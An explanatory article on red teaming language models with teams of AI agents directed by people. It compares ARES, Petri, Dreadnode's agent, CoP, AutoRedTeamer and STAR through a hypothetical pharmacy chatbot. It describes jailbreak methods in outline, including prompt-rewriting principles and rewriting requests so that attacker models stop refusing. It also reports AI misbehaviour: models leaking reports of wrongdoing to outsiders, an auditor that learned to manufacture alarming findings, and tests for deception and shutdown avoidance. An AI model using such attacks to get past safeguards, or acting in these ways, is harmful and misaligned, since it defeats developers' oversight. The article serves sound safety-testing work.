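# Red teaming language models with teams of AI agents directed by people

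## What red teaming is and why agents were added

Red teaming a language model means deliberately trying to make it fail, so that its developers learn its weaknesses before its users do. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes replies to what a person types. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. The term "red teaming" comes from military war-gaming. According to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), military red teams tried to think like the enemy to find the holes in their own side's plans. Computer security specialists adopted the practice, and AI developers then broadened it to look for hateful text, dangerous instructions, leaked personal data and bad advice as well as security holes. Either people or AI systems can do the attacking. The definition in OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024)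 covers both, and requires only that the exploration of risks be structured.

### Probes, failures and the attack success rate

The model or product under test is the target model. A tester opens with a probe, a first message meant to show whether the target model fails, and the target model replies. Single-turn testing ends with that reply. In multi-turn testing, the tester continues by following up a partial answer or approaching the subject from another angle. In *Beyond manual red teaming*, an account of testing at the AI company Faculty, Clarke (2026) favours multi-turn testing for high-risk subjects such as biosecurity. Single questions are easy to standardise and compare across models, but operational detail tends to come out over several exchanges, and a model may answer more cautiously when a question looks like a test.

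Whether a reply counts as a failure depends on the standard used, and projects set that standard in very different ways. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic asked paid crowdworkers to make an AI assistant behave badly. They left "harmful" undefined because they considered the concept complex and subjective. When several people then rated the same conversations, their agreement was low, at 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In *STAR* (2024), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at Google DeepMind set the standard in advance by giving each attacker one rule from a written safety policy and counting a breach of that rule as a failure.

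However, some of the most useful findings fall under no written rule. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that testers found GPT-4o, a model that can speak, sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked to. After such a finding, somebody has to decide whether to write a new policy or change the behaviour the developer wants.

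Once every attempt has a verdict, the verdicts can go into one number. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the scorer judges to have made the target model fail. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the scorer as a function J that returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise; J may stand for one person, several people or another model. Over n attempts,

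attack success rate = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n

so that 18,444 failures in 500,000 attempts give a rate of 3.7%. Red teaming used to yield mostly descriptions of weaknesses, and Chouldechova and colleagues see a growing reliance on the single figure. It inherits every mistake the scorer makes, and it describes the attempts that somebody chose to make.

Red teaming differs from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with fixed marking. A red teamer can choose each message based on the model's last reply, so Weidinger and colleagues treat red teaming as an adaptive complement to benchmarks. The two methods can give different results. Anthropic's researchers found that a simple safeguard, a set of sample conversations showing the model how to be helpful, honest and harmless, made their models less toxic on a fixed list of prompts. When Ganguli and colleagues later had people attack a model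 with that safeguard, the attackers' own ratings showed no discernible difference from a model without it. One explanation the researchers offer is that the fixed prompts were less adversarial than a person in conversation.

Developers can also turn the prompts from red teaming into a benchmark. Open-ended attacks on OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 exposed gaps in its safeguards, and OpenAI then had GPT-4 write a larger set of prompts based on the attackers' own. Ahmad and colleagues recommend this partly because a developer can rerun such a set quickly and cheaply on later models.

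### The limits of manual red teaming

Clarke rates the work of experienced specialists above anything a benchmark can produce, but names three limits of red teaming by hand. The most obvious is time, since an expert may have as little as ten hours to explore a whole domain of misuse. Good probes and follow-ups take thought, so the expert can pursue only a few lines of questioning in depth, and some of those lead nowhere.

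An hour of expert work may also find fewer flaws than it used to. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK government's AI Security Institute compared two leading models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests, took about 40 times as much expert effort for one model as for the other. The comparison concerns biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, and the Institute says progress elsewhere is patchy. It also found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

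Coverage, meaning how much of the intended area of risk the probes have reached, is uneven. Two experts who start with the same question soon ask different ones, because each follows the target model's replies and a personal instinct about where to press. Clarke considers that freedom a strength of manual work, but it makes a domain hard to cover systematically. Adding people helps less than one might expect. In Ganguli and colleagues' project, about 50 of some 300 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Some workers used a template to make small variations and finish more tasks, and nobody tried to get harmful program code out of the models, although their training data included code. Weidinger and colleagues write that attackers with open-ended instructions tend to drift towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, especially when the incentives reward harms that are easy to identify.

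Manual sessions are also hard to repeat or compare. If one expert gets a dangerous answer from a new model and another expert gets none from its predecessor, the difference may come from the models or from how each expert steered the conversation. A single conversation doesn't show how much a model's answers vary between attempts.

Other researchers add burdens that Clarke leaves out. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, point out that most organisations that adopt generative AI lack the people and expertise for rigorous testing, even though adapting a model to a new business creates failures that only a test within that business would find. They also stress the psychological strain of inventing and reading harmful material. Ganguli and colleagues' workers mostly reported enjoying the task, but they were free to choose subjects they could tolerate. Ahmad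 and colleagues add that as models grow more capable, a person needs more knowledge to judge whether an answer is dangerous. Automation does not obviously help with this, since somebody still has to check what the machines flag.

### From crowds to language models

An influential example of each method appeared in 2022. For the manual one, Ganguli and colleagues had 324 crowdworkers carry out 38,961 attacks on models of several sizes. At every turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave two chances to catch a failure and produced data for training safeguards. The researchers called fully manual work expensive and possibly slow at scale, and planned to compare it with automated methods.

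Earlier that year, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) had described one such method, in which a language model writes the probes. One model wrote questions, the target model answered them, and a classifier (a smaller model trained to recognise offensive text) picked out the failures. With a one-line instruction and no examples, the first model wrote half a million questions, which drew the 18,444 offensive replies in the calculation above. Ganguli and colleagues' workers rated about 35% of their own attempts as successes. These figures do not show whether people attack better than models, because the two projects used different target models, scorers and definitions of failure.

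Perez and colleagues also found that a question-writing model can settle on one successful pattern and repeat it, a weakness that has persisted in automated red teaming. They trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. Its success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Human attackers in an older dataset wrote openly offensive questions far more often than any of the models did, which suggested to Perez and colleagues that people and models find different failures. They presented their method as a complement to manual testing.

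Two years later, OpenAI still reported that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that did not work. To address this, it used a training method that also rewards an attacking model for departing from past attempts.

In STAR, Weidinger and colleagues addressed repetition by giving human attackers systematically varied instructions. The paper ends by proposing to divide the work between automated tools and people. The tools could explore a space of possible prompts by varying parameters, which are named features of a probe such as the rule under test or the type of user. People would define the areas of risk and handle edge cases, where experience and context matter most. ARES, the system that Clarke describes, divides the work in a similar way. A person names a guidance topic, which is the area of risk to explore, and software writes the probes, holds the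 conversations and scores them.

Research has moved towards automation faster than working red teams have. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 instances of red teaming, of which 38 were manual and 190 automated. The review draws on public reports, so its count reflects what researchers publish more than how companies divide their testing time. Of the 15 practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), 11 had high expectations of automated tools but did not rely on them. One reason they gave was that some content needs a person to judge it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the state of the art as a mix of automated and manual attacks.

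### What "multi-agent" means

Feffer and colleagues define an agent as any autonomous or semi-autonomous system that can evaluate a generative AI system, and most of the agents in their review run on generative models themselves. In multi-agent red teaming, one instance of a language model writes probes, another plays the user, and another scores the result. The same underlying model can fill every role under different instructions. Some of these agents plan over many steps and draw on a record of earlier attempts. Others are agents only in a loose sense, since each is a single prompted call that takes one set of instructions and returns one piece of text.

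The agents do the testing, and the target model can be an ordinary chatbot. For example, Park and colleagues use four agents to help people test a conversational shopping assistant: one proposes probes, one flags possible failures, one drafts reports and one combines the reports for the staff who must act on them. Testing a target that itself consists of several interacting agents is a different problem, which the Singapore Consensus singles out as particularly difficult.

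### Who directs the work

*PersonaTeaming* (2026) distinguishes human, automated and collaborative red teaming, and Ahmad and colleagues use much the same categories. The collaborative category is broad, because a person's job within it can range from writing every message to reading a report at the end. A more useful distinction is who decides what to send to the target model.

In some projects, a person chooses and runs the attack, and software makes the work faster. Microsoft's PyRIT, a library of attack and scoring components, is an example, since its operator has to write code, select the components and interpret the output. Most of Park and colleagues' system also works this way. An agent suggests probes, but the human tester decides what to test and how to continue each conversation.

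In the most automated systems, a person can start the agent with only a goal. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe a product of their company, Dreadnode, in which the operator states an objective in plain language. An agent then selects the attacks, runs them, grades the findings by severity and writes the report. The operator can still steer a good deal by redirecting the agent along the way. They say that the product cuts weeks of work to hours, and they report an attack success rate of about 85% against Meta's Llama Scout with no code written by a person. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, which was tried on a single model.

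Red teaming by teams of agents under human direction lies between the two. A person chooses the risk and sets the parameters and limits of a run (one execution of the pipeline with given settings). The agents write the probes, hold the conversations, and score them. People then read the results, decide which apparent failures are real, and pursue the promising ones by hand. This division of work is meant to remove the bottleneck in producing conversations while still having experts judge their content.

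The argument for keeping people in charge is that automated attackers miss some harms. Park and colleagues cite evidence that these attackers overlook harms specific to a domain and may miss the same things as the models they test. Models also can't reliably judge whether an answer is harmful in context, which can depend on who asked and what that person will do with it. Feffer and colleagues add that people always have some influence, because somebody wrote the instructions that even the most independent agent follows.

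## How the agents carry out a run

ARES, the Automated Red Teaming Emulation System, has only four parts, and most other pipelines of this kind are variations on them. Faculty developed it with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to test what information someone who wants to cause biological harm could get from language models. The AI Safety Fund paid for the work. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund's backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so companies whose models such a tool might test helped to pay for it. Clarke, who described ARES in June 2026, writes that it would be easy to adapt to other kinds of harm.

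### From guidance topic to scored conversation

A person begins a run by typing a guidance topic, such as a sub-area of biosecurity, and setting how long each conversation may last. In the first round, the probe generator writes a batch of opening questions based only on that topic.

ARES opens a separate conversation for each probe. The target model replies, and the simulated red teamer, a language model instructed to play the user, reads the reply and writes the next message. The two continue up to the set depth. ARES is therefore a multi-turn method, unlike the pipeline that Perez and colleagues built in 2022.

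After a conversation, the rater scores it on six criteria: actionability, accuracy, detail, willingness, relevance of the conversation and scale of harm. It also explains its reasoning, with citations. The next step depends on these scores, though experts who tried ARES had mixed trust in them.

That step belongs to the orchestrator, which runs the other parts in order over several rounds. After each round it returns the probes that led to higher-risk conversations to the probe generator, and the generator uses them to write the next batch. Clarke intends this to push the search into adjacent or neglected parts of the topic. In outline, with the settings of the example that follows, the loop looks like this:

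```
set topic, criteria, rounds = 4, probes_per_round = 40, max_user_messages = 6
promising = none

for each round:
    probes = probe_generator(topic, promising, probes_per_round)
    for each probe:
        conversation = probe + target_model(probe)
        while the user has sent fewer than max_user_messages:
            message = simulated_red_teamer(topic, conversation)
            reply   = target_model(conversation + message)
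            add message and reply to conversation
        scores = rater(conversation, criteria)
        store conversation and scores
    promising = probes from the highest-scoring conversations

a person filters the stored conversations, reads some and branches from a few
```

ARES gives the generator feedback only as text, by adding earlier probes to its instructions, and does not change the underlying model. Clarke suggests training that model on data from experts as a later step, which might give more varied probes and more precise follow-ups.

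The pipeline therefore adapts in two places. Within a conversation, the simulated red teamer reacts to the target model's last reply. Between rounds, the probe generator reacts to scores. The rater scores a whole conversation, but the generator gets back the probe that opened it, so a dull opening can get a high score because a clever fifth message led to a dangerous answer. This may be one reason for caution about the loop. Clarke lists as open questions whether returning high-scoring probes consistently produces better ones and whether ARES works against models with stronger safeguards.

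### A pharmacy chatbot

Suppose a chain of pharmacies runs a chatbot that answers patients' questions about prescriptions, side effects and opening hours. Its one firm rule is that it must not advise a patient to change a dose. It may repeat the dose on the prescription, but it should send any question about taking more, less or none of a medicine to a pharmacist.

A pharmacist directs the test. She types the guidance topic "advice to change the dose of a prescribed medicine" and asks for four rounds of 40 probes, with up to six messages from the simulated patient in each conversation. That makes 160 conversations and up to 960 replies from the chatbot. Faculty's trial with biologists also used 40 conversations per run.

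In the first round, one simulated patient has missed a morning tablet and asks whether to take two in the evening. Another feels drowsy and asks if half a tablet would be enough. A parent says a child has spat out some syrup. The chatbot refers most of them to a pharmacist, but in four conversations the simulated patient persists and the chatbot gives dosing advice, such as skipping the next tablet. Three of these conversations began with a missed tablet, and the fourth with a patient about to run out of medicine on holiday.

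The orchestrator returns those four probes to the generator. The second round brings more probes about missed tablets, and the first about patients who stretch a supply to save money. A weakness in one place has led the generator to a related situation that the pharmacist had not listed, which is how Clarke hopes the loop will work.

Adapting a pipeline to a new area means redefining what counts as a bad result, which takes more thought than changing the topic. In biosecurity, an accurate answer is more dangerous than an inaccurate one because it would help somebody carry out an attack, whereas for a patient the wrong dose is usually the greater danger. If the pharmacist kept ARES's accuracy criterion and still scored accurate answers as more dangerous, the worst advice could lower the score.

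When the run ends, the pharmacist has 160 conversations, which would take eight hours to read at three minutes each. ARES, a web application, lets her filter them by score, star the ones worth pursuing and hide the rest, such as one in which the chatbot only quoted the prescription. She won't see a failure that the rater scored low unless she also reads a sample of the low-scoring conversations.

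She can also branch a conversation at any point and take it over. In one thread, the chatbot refused twice and then began to discuss what "many patients" do. She branches there and writes the next message herself, as a patient who has already taken the extra tablet and wants to know about tomorrow. This lets her use her knowledge of how patients talk without having to start the conversation from scratch.

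In Clarke's description, the person acts mostly before and after the automated rounds. Planned improvements include finer control, such as arranging probes in stages. ARES keeps each run's settings and versions of its probes, conversations and scores, which helps when the pharmacy updates its chatbot. But reusing the same settings will not reproduce the same test, because the generator writes new probes. For a close comparison, the pharmacist would have to send the stored openings to both versions of the chatbot, and the conversations would still diverge after the first reply.

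### Starting from a goal or a scenario

Other designs differ mainly in what they ask of the person. The less the person supplies, the more the agents have to fill in.

Dreadnode's agent needs only a goal in plain language, such as finding out whether a model will produce discriminatory job advertisements. According to Dheekonda and colleagues, whose paper appeared in May 2026, the agent chooses its methods from a catalogue of more than 45 attack strategies, 450 transforms and 130 scorers. An attack strategy is a procedure for proposing a message, scoring the reply and refining the next attempt. A transform changes the form of a message, for example by translating it, and a scorer checks whether the attack worked. The agent writes a program that combines the methods it has chosen, then runs it. It also keeps a record of the session, so the operator can redirect it without explaining the task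 again.

ARES runs the same four parts each time, whereas Dreadnode's agent assembles a new workflow for each goal. The operator therefore doesn't have to learn the catalogue, but the result depends on how well the agent chooses. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally compared its choices with an expert's.

The case study tested Meta's Llama Scout on 68 goals, using three attack strategies and five transform settings, one of which was no transform. In about three hours the agent completed 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 individual trials. The paper reports an overall attack success rate of 85%, but the model complied less often than that. There were 401 full breaches (59.5%), 20 cases of partial compliance and 253 refusals. The 85% matches the paper's count of 573 "findings" of low severity or higher. Full and partial breaches account for only 421 of these, so the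 other 152 must come from attacks that the model refused, and 152 is also the number of findings graded as low severity. If "success" means that the model did what the attacker wanted, the rate is about 60%.

The case study is also better evidence about the target than about the catalogue. Attacks with no transform still reached 80% on the paper's measure, so disguising the messages added little against this model. Llama Scout is a mid-sized model from April 2025, and Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* points out that a high rate against it is weak evidence about frontier systems. Dheekonda and colleagues expect a full assessment to take days and estimate that manual work takes weeks, but they give no timed comparison.

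Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, requires more from the person, who writes seed instructions that each describe a scenario and the behaviour to look for. Besides compliance with harmful requests, these behaviours include deceiving the user, excessive flattery and attempts to avoid being shut down. An auditor model plans the test and plays every part except the target's. It writes the user's messages and the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to a model. If the target tries to use a tool, such as an email account, the auditor invents the result. A judge model scores the finished transcripts.

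The auditor thus does the work of both ARES's probe generator and its simulated red teamer. It can also roll a conversation back to an earlier point and try a different message, much as a person can by branching in ARES. In its basic form, Petri has no loop that carries scores from one scenario to the next, because it works through the seeds in parallel. People instead use the results of one run to improve the seeds for the next. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) recommends drafting seeds, trying them on a few models, reading the transcripts and revising any seed that misled the auditor.

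Anthropic first ran 111 seed scenarios against 14 models. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best overall at avoiding misaligned behaviour, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic called the evaluation very provisional, since 111 scenarios leave out many unusual cases and the auditors are AI systems with limits.

In the transcripts of the automated audit, several models given the role of an assistant inside an invented company tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders. Researchers then designed an experiment that changed one feature of the scenario at a time. They found that the models did this more when their instructions gave them more freedom to act and when the company's leaders were involved. Some models even tried to report plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets.

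Petri is now in its third version. In May, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic had handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools. Anthropic wants other developers to see the results as neutral, which is a reasonable concern when a company's own model ranks first in a test the company built. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool now comes with more than 170 seeds and 38 scoring dimensions, and a conversation lasts up to 30 turns unless the user changes the limit. The user chooses which model fills each role, and can write new seeds and scoring rules or switch off the rollback.

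An add-on called Dish gives up some of that control to make the test more realistic. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, the target runs inside the actual software of a coding agent, with its real system prompt and tools, but the auditor still supplies most of the tools' results. The documentation recommends plain Petri for testing a particular hypothesis and Dish for learning how a deployed coding agent would behave. In the pharmacy example, testers would similarly choose between a model playing a pharmacy assistant and the chatbot that patients use.

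### Starting from principles or a risk category

A person can also supply the methods. *CoP* (Xiong, Chen and Ho, 2025) gives an agent seven written principles for changing a prompt, each with a name and a short description. They cover ordinary operations such as rephrasing, lengthening or changing the style, and a user can add or remove one without retraining anything. CoP stands for "composition of principles", because the agent may apply several at once.

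CoP works on one forbidden request at a time. The agent writes an initial prompt and sends it to the target model. A judge model separately scores, from 1 to 10, how far the reply fulfils the original request and how closely the prompt still resembles that request. If the attempt fails, the agent picks a new combination of principles and rewrites the best prompt so far. A new version replaces the old one only if it scores higher. The process stops when an attempt succeeds or the attempts run out.

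Xiong and colleagues tested CoP on HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful requests. It succeeded on 71 to 77% of them against open models from Meta and Google, and on 88.75% against GPT-4 Turbo. They report an improvement of up to 19 times over earlier single-turn methods. That figure comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where CoP succeeded on 38% of requests and the best older method they ran succeeded on 2%. They tested this model on only 50 requests, so those rates would mean 19 successes against one. The improvement is real enough, but a second success for the older method would have halved the ratio.

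Because the principles have names, the person can see which ones the agent used. Successful attempts most often added context to the prompt, and shortening never appeared among the ten most common combinations. Xiong and colleagues infer that safeguards are weaker against added material than against condensed requests. But they counted only successful attempts, so a principle's count depends on both how well it works and how often the agent chose it. Separating the two would require data on failed attempts as well.

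*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) requires the least work from the person, since it can start from the name of a risk category, such as hate speech. One module breaks the category into components and generates settings in which each could arise. Another writes test prompts for them. A third chooses attacks from a library, and two more check whether the target model's reply was harmful and whether the prompt still belongs to the category.

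The system chooses each attack using a memory with three parts. The first stores earlier test cases and the attacks used on them, so that the system can look up cases similar to a new one. The second keeps running figures for each attack: how often it succeeded, how often the system tried it and how many queries it used. The third records what the system has already done to the current prompt. ARES gives its generator feedback on which openings did well, whereas AutoRedTeamer also learns which methods suit which kinds of request and can reuse that knowledge in later sessions.

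A separate agent enlarges the library by searching recent research papers for new attacks, writing code for the promising ones and testing them on a small set of requests. If an attack succeeds less than 30% of the time, the agent revises the code. On Llama 3.1 70B, the success rate was 75% with only human-designed attacks, 78% with only the agent's additions and 82% with both. Human-designed attacks therefore still raised the success rate of a system that its designers describe as fully automated.

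Zhou and colleagues report that AutoRedTeamer outperformed other methods against every model on 240 HarmBench requests, but their own figures show an older system with a higher success rate against GPT-4o, 76% to AutoRedTeamer's 69%. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AutoRedTeamer did much better than the others, at 28%. All these models, like the targets in the CoP experiments, date from 2024 or earlier.

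In a second test, the system received only the names of 314 risk categories. Its prompts succeeded 90% of the time against one small Llama model, compared with 21% for a benchmark of human-curated prompts on the same categories. Part of that gap must come from retries, because AutoRedTeamer can rewrite a failed prompt and try again, while the benchmark's prompts are fixed.

The pharmacy test would look different in each design:

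| Design | What the pharmacist would supply | What the agents would work out |
|---|---|---|
| ARES | The topic "advice to change the dose of a prescribed medicine" and a limit of six patient messages | The opening questions and all follow-ups |
| Dreadnode's agent | "Find out whether this chatbot will tell a patient to change a dose" | The attack strategies, transforms, scorers and the program that runs them |
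| Petri | A paragraph about a patient who has missed two tablets and is anxious to catch up | The patient's character and every message, with the option of going back |
| CoP | A request that the chatbot should refuse, and a list of ways to reword it | Which ways to combine, and in what order to try them |
| AutoRedTeamer | The category "unsafe medical advice" | The situations, the prompts and the attacks |

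In the last row, the short instruction "unsafe medical advice" also covers diagnosis, alternative remedies and emergency care, so many of the prompts might have nothing to do with doses. With the Petri paragraph, the auditor stays on the subject but tests only the patient the pharmacist thought of.

### Repetition and drift

A prompted generator can settle into one pattern even without the training that narrowed Perez and colleagues' model, because a language model given examples tends to write more like them. In the pharmacy run, three of the four probes that went back after round one concerned missed tablets. By round four, 30 of the 40 probes might concern them too. The scores would rise while the pharmacist kept learning the same thing. Clarke says that ARES still needs to improve probe diversity.

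Any pipeline that learns from its successes has a tension between repeating attacks that work and trying others. AutoRedTeamer partly addresses this. Its memory shows which attacks it has seldom used, and the module that selects attacks has to weigh those against the proven ones. But when a prompt fails repeatedly, the system replaces it with one modelled on the prompts that are succeeding, which again favours what already works.

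Drift is the opposite problem, where the agents keep finding new things to ask but move away from what the person wanted. An agent playing a patient may start by asking about a missed tablet and end up discussing the chatbot's opinion of drug prices. Xiong and colleagues saw their agent produce prompts that had lost the intent of the original request, and added the similarity score to catch them. If the score falls to a set threshold, CoP discards the prompt. However, their published algorithm tests for success before it tests for similarity, so a prompt that has drifted can still count as a success if the judge accepts the reply. The judge compares the reply with the original request, which gives some protection against this.

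The designs detect drift at different stages. AutoRedTeamer replaces a prompt that has left the category. In ARES, the rater applies a relevance criterion after the conversation ends. This is simpler, but an off-topic conversation still takes up one of the 40 places in the batch.

In Petri, drift often takes the form of implausible detail, which can reveal to the target that it is being tested. Anthropic found that when a seed was vague or lacked context, the auditor filled the gaps in ways no real user would. To fix this, people rewrote the seeds with more concrete background. A separate model also checked each of the auditor's messages before the target saw it, and requested a new version if the message seemed unrealistic.

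On Claude models, the new seeds reduced how often the target said it was being tested by a median of 21.7%. The checking model reduced it by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. But the more natural scenarios also hid the opportunity for bad behaviour among ordinary material, and some target models never came across it. The check is off by default in the current version of Petri.

Agents may also produce whatever the rater rewards. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an auditor with a reward based on how concerning its transcripts were rated by Petri's scoring. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same target, and by including targets with nothing wrong with them so that the auditor also learned when to report no problem. After this training,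 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 72.7 for audit quality, while the much larger Opus 4.6 scored 68.0.

ARES does not train its generator, so the pressure on it should be weaker. But its loop also selects for high scores, and a conversation can score high because it looks bad to the rater, even if it reveals no real weakness. A pharmacist might include a few questions that the chatbot is allowed to answer, such as what dose the prescription states, to check whether those conversations score low.

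### When the agents refuse

The models that write the probes also have safeguards, and they may refuse a legitimate tester's request to compose harmful questions because it resembles the misuse they were trained to decline. Xiong and colleagues found that their agent, which ran on Grok-2, refused to work on 16 of the 400 HarmBench requests (4%), including 13 from the benchmark's standard category. They added a preliminary step that rewrites such requests into a form the agent will accept.

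Dheekonda told Help Net Security that Dreadnode's orchestrating agent itself sometimes refuses to put together a legitimate test because the underlying model treats the operator's objective as harmful. Models with strong safeguards refuse most often on sensitive subjects such as self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. An ordinary program used as the orchestrator would not refuse, since it only passes messages along, but it also could not turn a plain-language goal into a plan.

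The simplest way to get around refusals is to use a more permissive model. For the Llama Scout case study, Dreadnode chose a Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI as both attacker and judge for this reason. However, a model that is willing to write attacks isn't necessarily good at writing them, and a model that is both willing and skilled may still judge the replies poorly. Using one model for both jobs also means that any blind spot it has will affect both the attacks it writes and its judgements of the replies.

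Refusals can also come from model providers. Meridian Labs warns Petri's users that a provider may block an account that generates too many harmful requests.

An agent's refusal is easy to mistake for good behaviour by the target model. If the probe generator refuses to write a question, the target is not tested on it, and a summary that counts only failures does not show that the question was never asked. Meridian Labs has changed Petri to make some of these cases visible. Petri now prints a warning when an audit ends without any successful turn from the target. When the judge refuses to score a transcript, Petri keeps the transcript and records the refusal in place of a score. But if the model that checks for realism refuses, the auditor's message goes through unchecked.

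In the pharmacy run, the probe generator might write probes about missed tablets but decline to write any that resemble a deliberate overdose. The pharmacist would then receive perhaps 36 probes instead of 40, and none would show a failure on overdose. Unless the pipeline reports the four missing probes, she could conclude that the chatbot handles deliberate overdose safely, even though no probe asked about it.

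## How a risk area is divided into parameters

In ARES, the probe generator determines which parts of a guidance topic to explore, so 30 of 40 probes on prescriptions could be about missed tablets. A person can prevent this by dividing the topic into parameters beforehand, listing the values each can take, and having the agents write probes for particular combinations of values, each called a cell.

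### One template, 360 cells

Suppose the pharmacy chain adds five rules to the one about doses. For her next test, the pharmacist chooses four parameters:

| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Rule the chatbot must keep | Do not advise a change of dose; do not diagnose; do not declare two medicines safe together; do not reveal another customer's prescription; do not advise against seeing a doctor; do not promise a cure |
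| User type | Patient, parent, carer, nurse |
| Use | A missed dose, a side effect, a new medicine, a lost packet, a trip abroad |
| Language | English, Spanish, Polish |

She needs only one template: "Write, in [language], the first message of a [user type] who wants help with [use]. Try to lead the chatbot to break this rule: [rule]." Filling the slots in every possible way gives

6 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 360

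cells from a list of 18 values. In one of them, a carer writes in Polish about a lost packet, and the rule under test is the one on other customers' prescriptions. The pharmacist would probably not have thought of that herself, and a generator that follows its past successes might never reach it. She can strike out any combination that makes no sense.

A cell is only an instruction, so a person or a model still has to write the message, and two messages for the same cell can differ a great deal. After the run, the pharmacist can also use the labels to count failures by language or user type without rereading the conversations.

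### STAR: people follow the template

In STAR, Weidinger and colleagues used a template of this kind to direct human attackers. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a Google model. For each conversation, software filled the template with random values for up to five parameters:

- the rule to break
- how adversarial to be (low, medium or high)
- the use to imitate, such as looking for information or entertainment
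- a topic, which the attacker chose before starting
- a demographic group to target, if the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes

The researchers used four labels for race, three for gender and eight combinations of the two, for a total of 15 groups. In one sample instruction, the attacker is asked to break a rule against enabling physically dangerous activities, to try any means of persuasion, and to pose as someone who wants to understand a subject. The attacker picks the topic and writes every message. Conversations averaged 16 turns, and the attackers spent 1,614 hours on them, or about 12 minutes per conversation.

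Weidinger and colleagues report in their abstract that these instructions led to "improved coverage of the risk surface". To test this, they compared STAR with two earlier datasets whose attackers had more open-ended instructions. Ganguli and colleagues collected one at Anthropic, and the other came from a three-day public contest at the 2023 hacker conference DEF CON. Weidinger's team took up to 4,000 conversations from each project, placed them on a map where conversations with similar content lie close together, and divided the map into 20 clusters.

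The results do not show that STAR had broader coverage than Anthropic's or DEF CON's red teaming. The map's caption describes their coverage and clustering as similar, and the cluster counts are consistent with that. STAR's conversations were slightly more concentrated, with 56% in the three largest clusters, compared with 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's.

STAR gave the researchers more control over which topics the attacks covered. About a quarter of its conversations were in a cluster on gender and race bias, a main target of its instructions, compared with 4% of Anthropic's and 1% of DEF CON's. DEF CON's largest clusters concerned the model's training, personal data and passwords, which the contest had not described as its main targets. The paper's discussion claims that STAR gives more intentional control without more clustering, and the figures support this narrower claim much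 better than the one in the abstract.

Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that even the narrower claim rests on an uncontrolled comparison. The three projects differed in their target models, attackers and aims as well as their instructions, and the map may partly reflect each model's writing style. To isolate the template's effect, researchers would have to split one pool of attackers at random, give half the template and half open instructions, and have everyone attack the same model.

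### Factorial designs and interactions

Because STAR combines parameters at random, Weidinger and colleagues call it "a kind of randomised factorial design". A factorial design varies several parameters together instead of one at a time, so every conversation provides evidence about all of them. If the pharmacist runs one conversation in each of her 360 cells, she gets 120 for each language, 90 for each user type, 72 for each use and 60 for each rule.

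The design can also reveal an interaction, where the effect of one parameter depends on the value of another. Suppose the chatbot failed at these rates:

| | Patient | Carer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2% | 8% |
| Polish | 8% | 2% |

The chatbot fails four times as often in some combinations of language and user type as in others. But both languages average a 5% failure rate, and so do both user types, so testing languages alone or user types alone would show no difference.

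STAR found an interaction between race and gender. Neither parameter alone made a significant difference to how often the target model produced hate speech or stereotypes. But a statistical model that allowed for combinations of race and gender fitted the results better than one that only added the two effects (p = 0.004 for hate speech and p = 0.016 for stereotypes). The target model was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, although further analysis found this effect for only some groups of non-white women.

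Studying interactions between parameters takes many conversations. Weidinger and colleagues point out that the number needed to compare every combination of two parameters reliably grows with the number of values of one multiplied by the number of values of the other, so they limited the number of demographic combinations. Researchers can add a parameter without collecting more conversations if they don't expect it to interact with the others, but a test without combinations could easily have missed the race and gender result.

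### AART: a model fills the slots

Other researchers at Google had already used parameters to direct a language model. *AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline in which the model also helps write the lists of values. The developers of an application first decide which dimensions matter, such as types of harm or regions of the world, and ask a model for examples of each. They then edit the lists and decide how often each value should appear. The model writes prompts for combinations of values and labels each prompt with its values.

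Radharapu and colleagues tried this on an imaginary writing assistant that had users around the world and had to refuse to help with dangerous or illegal activities. The three parameters were the activity, the format of the text (such as a Wikipedia article or a comedy routine) and the region. For each activity, the pipeline made two requests to the model, each with three random formats and three random regions. This produced 3,269 prompts.

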